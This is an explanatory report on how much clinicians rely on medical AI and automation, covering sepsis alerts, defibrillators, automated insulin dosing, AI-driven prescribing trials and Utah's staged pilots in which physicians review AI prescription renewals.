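Every alert also takes a clinician away from something else. Many American hospitals have used the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the company that supplies their medical records software. In an independent test, it caught only 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. A clinician would have to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. If each check takes five minutes, clinicians spend about 37 minutes on false alarms for every case the model finds.

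Even an accurate program produces many false alarms if few patients have the condition. The maker of the Catalan stroke software reports a sensitivity of 92.6% and a specificity of 92.9% on angiograms. If 11 of every 100 patients scanned have a large blocked artery, the program will flag about ten of them, along with six patients who don't have one. On plain scans, where it is less accurate, more than half of its alerts would be false. Olive-Gadea and colleagues therefore recommend using such software only when a clinician already has good reason to suspect a blockage.

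False alarms take up clinicians' time and also cause alert fatigue, in which clinicians who see too many of them start to dismiss alerts without reading them. A correct alert may then save no time. A hospital can reduce the number of alerts by raising the threshold, but the software will then miss more cases or catch them later. The TREWS researchers suggest giving priority to alerts about the patients at highest risk.

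Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 emergency and intensive care clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Three-quarters would trust AI recommendations for a stable patient, but only 44% would for a critically ill one. They were thus less willing to trust AI when there is less time to check it. Of 11 clinicians shown mock alerts, ten preferred an opt-in design, where nothing changes unless the clinician accepts the suggestion. These were reactions to hypothetical cases, and clinicians might feel differently about a system they had used for a year.

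### Advice in the middle of a resuscitation

An alert prompts a team to look at a patient. During a resuscitation, the team is already there, and AI could instead advise on what to do next. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this for injured children, who may need a blood transfusion or brain surgery within minutes.

In an online experiment, 35 surgeons, physicians and other providers from six health systems worked through 12 simulated cases under time pressure. They had no AI support in some cases. In others, a display summarized the patient's information as it came in, and in the rest it also gave a recommendation at the end. The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its advice, and made some of the recommendations wrong.

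Participants were more likely to decide correctly with the summary and recommendation than with no support, despite the wrong recommendations. The summary alone made no significant difference compared with no support. But the two kinds of support didn't differ significantly from each other either, so it isn't certain that adding the recommendation helped. Neither kind slowed decisions. Many participants had decided before the recommendation appeared, and then used it as a check.

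Providers disagreed sharply about whether they wanted AI recommendations. Some liked being able to check their own decisions, while others thought the recommendations lacked nuance and could bias them. Mastrianni and colleagues also worry that recommendations could hinder team discussion, and they want hospitals to settle in advance who is liable when a provider follows bad advice or rejects good advice.

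Timing the AI's recommendation would be harder in a real emergency. In the experiment, the recommendation came at the end of each case. In a trauma room, information keeps arriving, so the AI can either advise early on incomplete data or wait until the team may have already acted. Earlier experiments with people who weren't medical experts suggest that this choice matters. Swaroop and colleagues found that participants under time pressure responded faster, and about as accurately, when they saw the AI's recommendation before forming their own opinion. But Rastogi and colleagues found that people who saw a wrong prediction first were better at moving away from it when they had more time.

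### Urgent advice under American rules

The FDA has a concern close to that last result, and its January 2026 guidance keeps software for time-critical decisions under the device rules. Software that issues sepsis alerts or recommends transfusions can therefore count as a device because the decision is urgent, even if it shows its reasons clearly. The guidance is less strict about other advice. For example, when only one option is clinically appropriate, the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules merely because a program recommends only that option, but the program must still meet the other conditions.

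The 2016 exemption for decision support excludes any software that analyzes medical images, so stroke software that looks for blocked arteries counts as a medical device regardless of how much time the doctor has.

Software that counts as a device may still give urgent advice, but its developer generally has to satisfy the FDA that it is safe and effective before selling it. This is a reasonable way to divide the checking. A physician with half an hour can examine the reasoning in each case. When there are only two minutes, the physician mostly has to decide whether to trust the software, so someone has to test it thoroughly beforehand. The experiment with injured children fits this view, since imperfect advice still helped, but presumably only because most of it was right.

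The rule doesn't cover everything that makes an alert useful. A hospital can buy a well-tested program and then set the threshold so low that nobody reads the alerts, or send the alerts to a team with no one free to respond.

### A machine that gives the shock

When a clinician has too little time to check the machine's decision, another option is to let the machine act. *Expectations and attitudes towards medical artificial intelligence* (Amann, Vayena and colleagues, 2023) reports that few of the 34 stroke survivors, relatives and health professionals interviewed thought fully autonomous medical AI was realistic in the near future. But automatic defibrillators have made one life-or-death decision, whether to give a shock, for decades, usually with simpler algorithms than today's AI.

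In many cardiac arrests, the heart quivers instead of pumping, and an electric shock can restore a normal rhythm. A bystander sticks two pads on the patient's chest, and the defibrillator analyzes the rhythm. If a shock could help, a semi-automatic device charges and prompts the bystander to press a button. A fully automatic one warns everyone to stand clear, then gives the shock itself.

The bystander who presses the shock button formally makes the final decision, but usually can't read a heart rhythm and so has no basis for disagreeing with the diagnosis. Pressing the button on a semi-automatic device also won't deliver a shock unless the device has found a suitable rhythm. The bystander's role is to check that nobody is touching the patient, since anyone who is might also get a shock and the device can't detect them.

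Requiring a rescuer to press a button before a defibrillator delivers a shock probably adds little time. Valenzuela and colleagues (2000) studied casinos where security officers used defibrillators before paramedics arrived. In witnessed collapses, the officers attached the device after an average of 3.5 minutes and the first shock came after 4.4. Speed mattered, since 74% of patients survived if they got the shock within three minutes, compared with 49% if it came later. Removing the button could save only part of the 54 seconds between attachment and shock, because the device also needs time to analyze the rhythm and charge. Getting the defibrillator to the patient took almost four times as long, so a casino could probably save more time by installing more defibrillators than by buying fully automatic ones. Fully automatic models may help more when the rescuer is untrained and afraid to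 press the button.

The obvious danger is that the machine gives a shock while someone is touching the patient. The European Resuscitation Council's 2010 guidelines cite two experiments with manikins. In one, untrained nursing students made fewer safety errors with a fully automatic device than with a semi-automatic one. In the other, automatic shocks were no less safe when untrained members of the public used the device. The guidelines note that there were no data from real patients to confirm this.

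Implanted defibrillators go further, because they monitor the heart all day and treat it with no rescuer present. They can also treat a fast but harmless rhythm by mistake. In a trial of 1,500 patients, Moss and colleagues (2012) compared the usual settings, which allowed treatment from 170 beats a minute, with one that withheld treatment below 200. The higher threshold reduced the risk of a first inappropriate treatment by 79% and the risk of death by 55% over an average of 1.4 years. Physicians made their decision when they chose the threshold, and did not have to review each shock before it happened.

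## Drug doses set by software

A physician can choose the threshold for an implanted defibrillator and leave it unchanged for months. Doses of insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar (glucose), are harder to set in advance because the right dose changes with every meal, walk and illness. People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, so they have to replace it. If they take too little, high glucose slowly damages their eyes, kidneys and nerves, and can become an emergency within hours. If they take too much, their glucose can fall so low that they lose consciousness.

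### 288 decisions a day

An automated insulin delivery system consists of a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and an algorithm that adjusts the pump. About every five minutes, the sensor sends a reading from just under the skin. The algorithm predicts where glucose is heading, allowing for insulin that the pump has already given, and the pump then delivers more, less or none. In a much simplified form, the calculation is:

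dose = (predicted glucose − target)/sensitivity − insulin still active

Suppose the algorithm predicts a glucose level of 210 milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL), the target is 110, and one unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose by 50. Closing the gap would take 2 units. If 1.2 units from earlier doses have yet to act, the formula subtracts them and gives a dose of 0.8 units. The system gets a new reading five minutes later, so it can correct some of its mistakes.

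Software that sets a dose every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. A physician who spent ten seconds approving each one would need 48 minutes a day for a single patient. Ten patients would take eight hours, spread over day and night. Physicians cannot review every dose in advance at this pace, so they and their patients have to make their decisions in other ways.

| Decision | Who makes it | How often |
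|---|---|---|
| Glucose target | Physician and patient | At the start, with occasional changes |
| Insulin needed per gram of carbohydrate | Physician and patient | Mostly at clinic visits |
| Dose for a meal | Patient, by entering the food | At each meal |
| Background insulin | Algorithm | About every five minutes |

Nallicheri, Mahoney and colleagues (2022) explain in *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* that some systems also give extra doses to correct high glucose, but users still have to dose for food. The software therefore makes fewer decisions than the word "automated" suggests. The choice of glucose target also makes a large difference to results. *First Outpatient Evaluation of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System* describes a study of the Omnipod 5, which let users choose a target between 110 and 150 mg/dL. Children's glucose was in the healthy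 range 71% of the time at a target of 110 and 62% at 130. The study had only 36 participants, who used each target for a few days, so these figures are rough.

### Almost three more hours in range

Trials of these systems usually measure time in range, the share of the day that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* combines seven randomized trials of one system, Control-IQ. Time in range was 11.75 percentage points higher with the system than with standard therapy, or about 2 hours and 50 minutes more each day.

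Very young children gained about as much. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* includes Wadwa and colleagues' trial of 102 children aged two to five. Time in range rose from 57% to 69% with Control-IQ, and from 55% to 56% with standard care.

The trials don't show that automation increased dangerous lows, which is a risk if a system raises time in range just by giving more insulin. In *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump*, 36 adults used an automated system for 12 days and a sensor and pump without automation for another 12. Automation raised time in range from 61% to 69% and cut time below range from 3.5% to 1.6%, or from about 50 minutes a day to 23. In the Control-IQ trials, automation made no significant difference to daytime lows.

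In these trials, the software mostly took over work from patients and parents. Physicians had not been adjusting pumps overnight before automation, so they gave up little authority that they had been using. That may be one reason this form of pure reliance has caused less argument than mammograms that no radiologist reads.

### What goes wrong with the loop

Meals cause the most common failures. Insulin from a pump takes longer to act than a sugary meal takes to raise glucose, so a patient who forgets to enter lunch will have high glucose for hours, even if the algorithm responds to the first rise. A patient who enters a meal and then doesn't eat it will have low glucose instead.

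Sensors can also be wrong. Lying on a sensor can make it read falsely low, and the pump then withholds insulin that the patient needs. A falsely high reading is more dangerous, because the pump may give insulin to someone whose glucose is already falling. If the thin tube under the skin blocks or comes loose, the system counts insulin as delivered when it never reached the patient. Pump users normally take no long-acting insulin, so they can become seriously ill within hours if delivery stops.

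A physician approving each dose would catch few of these errors, because they would see the same false reading the algorithm used. The patient knows whether they ate lunch or slept on the sensor, and can check a suspicious reading with a finger prick. An alarm that reaches the patient or a parent is therefore the useful safeguard.

The automation also switches off at times, for instance when the sensor loses its connection. In the 36-adult trial, it was active 90.2% of the time. Breton and Kovatchev (2021), in *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology*, followed 9,451 users for a year and found it was active a median of 94.2% of the time, so the typical user went without it for about 84 minutes a day. Patients therefore still need to know how to dose insulin themselves, just as a breast screening program needs spare readers to be able to switch off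 its AI.

### A voice assistant that adjusts insulin

People with type 2 diabetes who need insulin often start with one long-acting injection a day. Clinicians begin with a low dose and raise it in steps, a process called titration. Each step is simple but usually has to wait for a clinic visit, and visits are typically three to six months apart.

*Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) tested a way to avoid that wait. The trial randomly assigned 32 adults from four Stanford primary care clinics to two groups of 16 and followed them for eight weeks. Everyone received an Amazon smart speaker. In the usual-care group, the speaker only reminded patients to fill in a log, and their clinicians adjusted the insulin. In the other group, patients spent about two minutes a day reporting their morning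 glucose and recent insulin use to the voice assistant, which then told them how much to inject.

| Over eight weeks | Voice assistant | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to the optimal dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Dose changes per patient | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Patients who reached their glucose goal | 13 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Episodes of low glucose, none severe | 11 | 10 |
| Visits to a diabetes clinician per patient | 1.3 | 1.3 |

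The median for usual care is "more than 56 days" because fewer than half of those patients had reached the optimal dose when the trial ended. Nayak and colleagues counted a dose as optimal once a patient's morning glucose averaged within the goal for three days.

The AI only held the conversation. The doses came from fixed rules based on guidance from two American societies of endocrinologists (hormone specialists). A rule might, for example, add two units whenever morning glucose has been above the goal for three days. Before a patient started, their clinician chose the starting dose, the glucose goal and the instructions for changing the dose. The same answers always produced the same dose, and a careful patient could have worked out the dose from a printed chart.

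This was still pure reliance, because no clinician approved the individual doses. Nayak and colleagues describe the dosing as autonomous, but they also write that they did not design the technology to let the AI "independently decide the dose titration". Both descriptions are fair, because the clinics let the software apply a dosing rule that clinicians still chose. The clinicians could also watch the data as it came in, and they changed the instructions or the dose for four of the 16 patients.

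In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three coauthors published an essay in the medical journal *JAMA* predicting that AI alone could soon provide better care than physicians who use AI. They cite the 15-day result among their evidence, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). The trial is weak support for that claim because it compared software applying physicians' rules every day with physicians applying their own judgment about once a month. The software could have produced better results even if none of its decisions were better than the physicians'.

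A nurse who phoned each patient twice a week might have done as well. Some health systems already use nurses and pharmacists this way, and earlier studies found that patients can safely adjust their own insulin if someone teaches and monitors them. The trial didn't include either alternative. Its results may also exaggerate the benefit, because average morning glucose rose by 23 mg/dL in the usual-care group, and patients reported most of the data themselves. Sixteen patients are too few to establish safety. None had severe low blood sugar, but the true risk over eight weeks could still be as high as one in six.

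### Seven small steps

The voice assistant calculated each dose instantly, but a clinician at a visit would have needed only a minute or two. Patients using the assistant gained five or more weeks because their doses changed more often, about every 8 days compared with about every 35 for the other patients.

A simple formula separates the two kinds of speed. If reaching the right dose takes *n* changes, each change needs an interval *i* to show its effect or to bring the next appointment, and approval takes an additional time *w*, then:

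time to the right dose = n × (i + w)

Suppose a patient starts on 10 units, needs 24, and goes up by 2 units at a time, which takes seven changes.

| Interval between changes | No wait for approval | Two-day wait for approval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 21 days | 35 days |
| 3 weeks | 147 days | 161 days |
| 3 months | 630 days | 644 days |

Waiting for approval adds 14 days in every row, which is a serious delay for a patient whose dose changes every three days but hardly noticeable for one who sees a clinician every three months. (Clinicians who see patients rarely would probably make bigger dose changes, so the last row is pessimistic.) A clinic that moves from three-month visits to changes every three weeks saves 469 days, even if the switch adds a two-day wait for approval of each change. Removing the physician's approval matters only once the clinic has shortened the intervals.

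The physician's workload follows the same pattern. If a physician has 200 patients and each approval takes two minutes, approving dose changes every three weeks would take about 19 minutes a day. Approving them every three days would take more than two hours a day, and a queue could start to form.

### Advice at the level of a specialist

Advice4U, a trial by Nimri and colleagues, tested software that works at the slower pace. The software analyzes the glucose and pump records of people with type 1 diabetes and recommends new pump settings, which a physician can approve before the patient uses them, so this is partial reliance. *Utility and precision evidence of technology* reports that the trial randomized 122 children and adults and lasted six months. Patients in the software group had their doses adjusted every three weeks, according to *Artificial intelligence-driven therapeutics for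 disease modification in type 1 diabetes*, and physicians at specialized diabetes centers intensively adjusted the other patients' doses.

The software was "non-inferior" to the specialists on time in range, meaning the trial ruled out that it was worse by more than a preset margin. The trial didn't show that the software was better or faster. *Algor‐Ethics in Diabetes Care* reports that AI dosing tools were also non-inferior to expert endocrinologists in randomized trials of hospital patients with type 2 diabetes.

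Advice4U is in one way a harder test than the voice-assistant trial, because the software competed with specialists who were paying close attention. Most patients get less. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision Support Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* (Tyler and Jacobs, 2020) notes that clinicians typically adjust insulin for type 1 diabetes only every several months. If software can prepare advice of specialist quality, a general clinic could offer an adjustment every three weeks and still have a physician approve it. By the arithmetic above, the approval would add little delay for those patients.

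Patients make the final decision on most insulin doses and may not trust software's recommendations. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a trial by Unsworth and colleagues in which adults with type 1 diabetes used an ordinary dose calculator and one that adapted to them using AI. They accepted 93.5% of the ordinary calculator's meal doses but only 78.7% of the AI's, and often took less insulin than the AI recommended. Their glucose control was no better with the AI. The analysis included only 33 people, so it is hard to say whether they were right to reject the AI's advice.

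### A prescription after a transplant

The insulin programs adjust a drug that someone has already prescribed, whereas daGOAT, developed at the Institute of Hematology in Tianjin, China, determines whether a patient should start one. It is for patients who have had a transplant of blood-forming cells from a partly matched donor, usually a relative. These patients can develop graft-versus-host disease, in which the donor's immune cells attack the patient's own tissues. The severe form can be fatal. The drug ruxolitinib can dampen the attack, but it can also lower blood counts and make infections more likely, which is a reason not to give it to everyone.

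The model tracks more than 140 changing measurements for each patient, according to *Physician-complementing artificial intelligence in haematology* (Chen and Gale, 2026). It sorts patients by risk of severe disease, and each risk level has a fixed prescription. The trial's registry entry, reproduced by Syfrah (2022), gives high-risk patients 5 milligrams of ruxolitinib twice a day and moderate-risk patients half as much, both until at least day 60 after the transplant. Low-risk patients get only the usual preventive treatment. Physicians wrote these rules in advance, as they did for the voice assistant, but nobody could work out the risk level from a printed chart.

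Chen and colleagues published the trial in 2025. The registry lists 115 participants and one treatment group, with severe disease in the first 100 days as the main outcome. LaRocco, Tan and colleagues know of no other published prospective trial of autonomous AI prescribing (*The Clinician's Veto*, 2026).

Physicians could change or decline any prescription. Chen and Gale, who both worked on the trial, say most physicians and patients agreed to let the AI prescribe. Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2026) call compliance "high" in *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription*, a survey by the same research group, but don't say how many prescriptions physicians refused. Even if they had refused one in ten, that would be only about a dozen patients, too few to show whether the refusals did more good than harm.

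The lack of a control group is a bigger limitation. A low rate of severe disease could be due to the drug, the choice of patients or good care at an experienced center. A randomized trial with 438 participants was due to begin in June 2026, according to another registry entry on Syfrah (2026). Its control group will get standard prevention without ruxolitinib, so the trial can show whether the model and drug together prevent severe disease. It won't show whether the model chooses patients better than a transplant physician would, or whether giving everyone the drug would work as well. A hospital deciding how much authority to give the model would need those comparisons too.

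### Approval or veto

LaRocco and colleagues describe daGOAT's prescriptions as "subject to physician veto", but people also call review before action a "veto". In the system that Zhang and colleagues propose for wider use, the software fills in the prescription and the physician clicks "Submit", edits it or clicks "Void". Zhang and colleagues call this "conditional autonomous" AI, but it is partial reliance, because a prescription reaches the patient only if someone submits it.

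Survey results on prescribing AI also depend on whether a physician has to approve each prescription. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 2,708 Chinese physicians, and 78% expected to be ready for drug-prescribing AI within five years. LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 136 American prescribers, and at most about 5% supported autonomous AI for new prescriptions. Culture may explain part of this gap, but the questions were different, so the two groups may disagree less than the percentages suggest. The Americans were judging AI that prescribes without a clinician's sign-off. *Factors Affecting the Receptiveness of Chinese Internists and Surgeons* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2025), the protocol for the Chinese survey, describes a video shown to the physicians first, in which the system carries out a prescription if the physician thinks it is "safe, reasonable, and economical". About two-thirds of the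 Chinese physicians also valued their own autonomy above the AI's effectiveness.

### What a veto costs in time

A true veto requires treatment to wait until the physician has had time to object. For a drug like ruxolitinib, the delay hardly matters. In the planned trial, each patient's risk is predicted between days 17 and 23 after the transplant, and treatment then lasts until at least day 60. If physicians had 12 hours to object, a patient due to start on day 23 would lose about 1% of the treatment period. For an insulin pump, even a five-minute wait would last until the next decision, when the dose might already be wrong.

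A physician who is paying attention could approve ruxolitinib quickly too, so the two arrangements differ mainly when the physician isn't paying attention. Suppose the software writes 100 prescriptions and physicians fail to open ten of them in the first day. If the hospital requires approval, those ten patients get the drug late. If it uses a veto, those ten patients start the drug before any physician has reviewed the prescription. A veto suits treatments where delay does more harm than a few unnecessary doses, and approval suits treatments where the first dose can do serious damage.

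Ruxolitinib is somewhere in between. The patient takes it for weeks, so a physician who misses the deadline can still stop it the next day, and the trial's rules already call for halving or stopping the dose if white blood cells fall too far. A physician can't stop a defibrillator shock once it has been delivered. The authority to stop a long treatment therefore matters more than the authority to block its first dose, as long as someone keeps checking the patient.

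### What a veto preserves

A veto lets the physician use information that the model lacks, such as that the patient is about to have an operation or fears infection more than graft-versus-host disease. The physician is much less able to dispute the risk estimate itself. Chen and Gale describe an older study in which cancer specialists said they needed 15 facts about a patient to judge whether a transplant was appropriate, but their recommendations depended on only three or four. A physician with a few minutes can't review 140 measurements.

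Physicians who have only a veto also no longer initiate the decision. The software proposes a dose and sets a deadline, and the dose goes ahead unless the physician finds a reason to object in time. Without the software, nothing is prescribed until the physician acts. In the Chinese survey, 47% of physicians said the AI must explain its reasoning when its recommendation differs from theirs. An explanation would make objecting easier, but only for physicians who have formed their own opinion to compare with it.

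It is unclear who is responsible when a clinician misses the deadline to veto an AI's decision. LaRocco and colleagues asked their American prescribers, most of whom worked in a single university hospital system, to imagine that an AI's new prescription had seriously harmed a patient. In some versions the AI acted without alerting the clinician, and in others it referred the case to the clinician, who agreed and recorded why. The prescribers held organizations more responsible than individuals in every version, but the gap was smallest when the clinician had agreed to a prescription that the AI had marked as uncertain. None of the versions involved a clinician who received a notice and let the deadline pass. A hospital that uses a veto would have to decide in advance whether letting the deadline pass counts as consent.

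## Prescriptions renewed by AI in Utah

A health system can start by requiring a physician to approve every prescription an AI writes, then phase out that requirement as the software builds up a track record. Utah is trying this with prescription renewals.

When a prescription for a long-term drug runs out, the patient needs a clinician to renew it, usually at the same dose. Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to ask a chatbot made by Doctronic instead. State law lets only licensed professionals prescribe, but Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend such a rule while a company tests a product, if the agency that enforces the rule agrees.

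At first, Utah relied only partially on AI to renew prescriptions, because a physician had to approve each renewal before it went to a pharmacy. Early reports made the reliance sound complete. Fortune (2026) announced an AI that prescribes with "no doctor required". *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) also calls the chatbot an autonomous agent, but notes that physicians check its work at first.

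### From the pill bottle to the pharmacy

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, describes each step of a renewal. The patient creates an account, proves their identity through an outside service, and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose from the photograph and checks that the name matches. It then searches Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records, for a more recent prescription. If it finds one with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a physician.

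Next, the chatbot asks the patient what the drug is for, how they take it and whether it works. It also checks for side effects, allergies, interactions with other drugs and recent changes in health. If the answers fit its guidelines, the patient gets a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. Patients can also ask for a physician at any point. A renewal costs $4, and patients whom the AI doesn't clear can have a free video visit with a physician, according to Medical Economics (2026).

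At first, the AI could renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, from vitamin D to blood thinners. The state has since removed two: flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills. The AI may not renew controlled substances such as opioids, start a patient on a new drug or change a dose. It therefore decides less than daGOAT, the software that chose which patients should start ruxolitinib in the transplant trial.

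Once the physician's approval is no longer necessary, this will be an escalation-only arrangement like eye screening with LumineticsCore.

### Withdrawing the physician in stages

In phase 1 of the Doctronic pilot, a physician reviews each renewal before the pharmacy receives it. In phase 2, which covers the next 1,000 patients, the pharmacy receives each renewal immediately and a physician reviews it afterward. In phase 3, physicians review a sample of 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

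Phase 1 originally covered the first 250 patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since made it longer, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Each group of drugs now needs 250 filled prescriptions of its own, and the office has to approve the move to phase 2. The change is sensible because 250 safe renewals of allergy pills are little evidence of how the AI handles blood thinners.

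The original agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but doesn't set a minimum rate, as Legion Health's agreement does. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with Legion's AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which they review in advance, and in more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterward. That allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. Legion's AI renews psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, but not antipsychotics or benzodiazepines, and it must escalate at any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy.

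An AI could easily pass or fail the first of these tests by luck. A system that physicians would disagree with on 3% of all requests would have about a one-in-eight chance of passing, and one they would disagree with on only 1% would have a one-in-nine chance of failing. The first system would almost certainly fail the second test, but by then about 30 disputed decisions would already have taken effect.

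In October 2026, Utah went beyond renewals and let an AI from Nolla Health diagnose acne and write initial prescriptions. The AI may prescribe only creams and gels, and it may not treat minors, people with severe acne, or anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding.

Nolla's AI also gains authority in stages, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. In the first stage, two physicians must approve each prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. The AI can advance only if, across hundreds of cases, physicians agree with it at least 95% of the time and it misses none of its safety exclusions. In the next stage, physicians review its decisions weekly, after they are made, and in the last stage they check at least 10% of them each month. After a severe adverse event, the company must return to full physician review.

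| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI decides | Renewals of about 190 drugs | Renewals of some psychiatric drugs | Acne diagnosis and first prescription |
| Review before action | First 250 prescriptions in each drug group | First 250 requests | Every prescription in the first stage |
| Review after action | Next 1,000 | Next 1,000 | Weekly in the second stage |
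| Later checks | 5% to 10% each month | Monthly sample | At least 10% each month |
| Agreement required | No figure in the original agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95% |

Seven months after its pilot began, Doctronic was still in phase 1 but expected to move to automated renewals soon, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The Department of Commerce gives no count of Legion's requests, so it is unclear whether Legion has passed its first 250. Nolla's pilot began with physicians reviewing every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026). None of these accounts describes a prescription issued without a physician's approval.

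### The first nine months

On October 22, 2026, the Utah radio station KUER published data obtained by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project, which Doctronic had reported to the state. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) relays the main figures. Patients made 2,317 requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and had safety concerns.

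One-quarter is surprisingly low, because the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months. The two figures may be based on different sets of requests. If the 72% covers only requests that reached a clinical decision, 600 renewals imply about 830 such requests. The other 1,500 or so might include people who gave up, couldn't prove their identity or asked for a drug that wasn't on the list. That is a guess, and the AI may also have escalated more cases as the pilot went on.

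Doctronic has said that its AI agrees with physicians 97% of the time. According to Fierce Healthcare, the first physician agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. In the remaining cases, the first physician wanted more information, and a second physician looked at the request. The 97% counts every renewal that either physician considered appropriate.

Out of 1,000 recommended renewals, then, the first physician approved 910, the second approved another 60, and neither approved the last 30. The second review could only raise the agreement rate, because it covered the disputed cases but not the 910 that the first physician had approved. A fairer test would also send a sample of those 910 to a second physician, who would probably disagree with some of the approvals. But physicians differ about how much to ask before renewing a drug, so 91% may be too harsh a measure. Both 91% and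 97% are below the 98% that Legion needs.

The 13 flagged renewals are consistent with the 97%. If physicians reviewed about 600 renewals, 13 is a little over 2%, close to the 3% that neither physician approved in the earlier data. In phase 1, a physician can stop such a renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In phase 2, the pharmacy would have received all 13 before a physician objected. In phase 3, physicians review a 10% sample, so they would probably have looked at only one of the 13, though a pharmacist might have questioned others.

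Reviewing a sample is also a poor way to find rare errors. Suppose the AI makes 1,000 renewals a month and five of them are seriously wrong. Physicians who review 10% of the renewals would have about a 41% chance of seeing at least one of the five, and those who review 5% would have about a 23% chance.

Doctronic also reports no adverse events. This is reassuring about the service, but it is weak evidence that the AI is safe on its own, because a physician checked its renewals first. Most of the data comes from Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has now asked ten volunteer clinicians to review it. Carney and Tipton, writing for the American College of Physicians, urged the state's medical licensing board to oppose autonomous renewals until there is independent evidence that they are safe and effective.

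That evidence will take a long time to collect. The agreement sorts the drugs into nine classes. If these are the groups that must each reach 250 prescriptions, at most two could have done so by September. Even if demand were equal across the classes, all nine would need a total of 2,250 prescriptions, which would take almost three years at the current pace of fewer than 70 a month. The office can let a pilot run for at most three years, including extensions.

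### Minutes, hours or weeks

A new patient in Utah may wait weeks or months for an appointment, and the AI could cut the wait to minutes, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). But neither the state nor Doctronic appears to have published a measured renewal time. About three months after the launch, the office wrote in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefits for later phases.

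The time from a request to its arrival at the pharmacy becomes a required measure only in phase 3. This is odd, because the agreement says the system logs every decision point, so Doctronic could probably calculate the time now. Without figures from phase 1, nobody will be able to tell how much time the state saved by removing the physician's approval.

For example, suppose the interview takes 5 minutes and a physician gets to each case after an average of four hours. The second row of the table uses the 72% renewal rate from the first five months. In the third row, the AI also renews the 31% of escalated cases in which physicians called the escalation "overly cautious".

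| Arrangement | Patients who wait for a physician | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Physician approves every renewal | 100% | 245 minutes |
| AI renews 72% by itself | 28% | 72 minutes |
| AI renews 81% by itself | 19% | 51 minutes |

When a physician must approve renewals in advance, patients spend 98% of the time waiting for the physician, so the AI's speed hardly matters. Without advance approval, most patients are done in five minutes, but those whom the AI escalates still wait just as long. Their waits account for almost all of the 72-minute average, and some of these patients have new symptoms or conflicting prescriptions and may need an answer most.

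LaRocco and colleagues argue in their 2026 survey paper on AI prescribing that required escalation can turn an autonomous system back into a supervised one. How far this applies to Doctronic depends on how many requests it escalates to physicians. At an escalation rate of 28%, the AI would still decide most cases. If most of the 1,700 requests that the AI didn't complete went to physicians, it would in practice be sorting requests for them.

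Doctronic says it can adjust the AI to approve more cases. That would save time, but the AI could then approve some of the 69% of escalated cases in which physicians thought it was right to stop. The state writes that under its agreements, companies gain nothing by escalating less. But Doctronic normally charges $39 for a video visit and offers one free to patients whom the AI doesn't clear, so each escalation may cost it far more than the $4 it earns.

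Partial reliance, which takes four hours in the example, would already save a patient more than 99% of a three-week wait for an appointment. Someone who asks for a renewal a week before the pills run out gains nothing from getting it in five minutes rather than four hours. The extra speed matters most to people who have already run out, but Utah pharmacists can give many of them an emergency supply without a prescriber's permission if the pharmacy has the prescription on file and the drug isn't a controlled substance.

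The better argument for removing the approval is that physicians' time is limited. Adam Oskowitz, a physician who co-founded Doctronic, told the Associated Press that he imagines doctors managing thousands more patients than they can today (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, ABC News, 2026). But the pilot is too small for this to matter yet. At two minutes each, the first reviews of 600 renewals would take a total of 20 hours over nine months.

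### The licensing board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of it only after the launch. It wrote that a clinician must reassess the patient at every refill, because patients may otherwise stay on the wrong treatment for months or years. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that blood thinners, for example, become dangerous if the patient develops a stomach ulcer.

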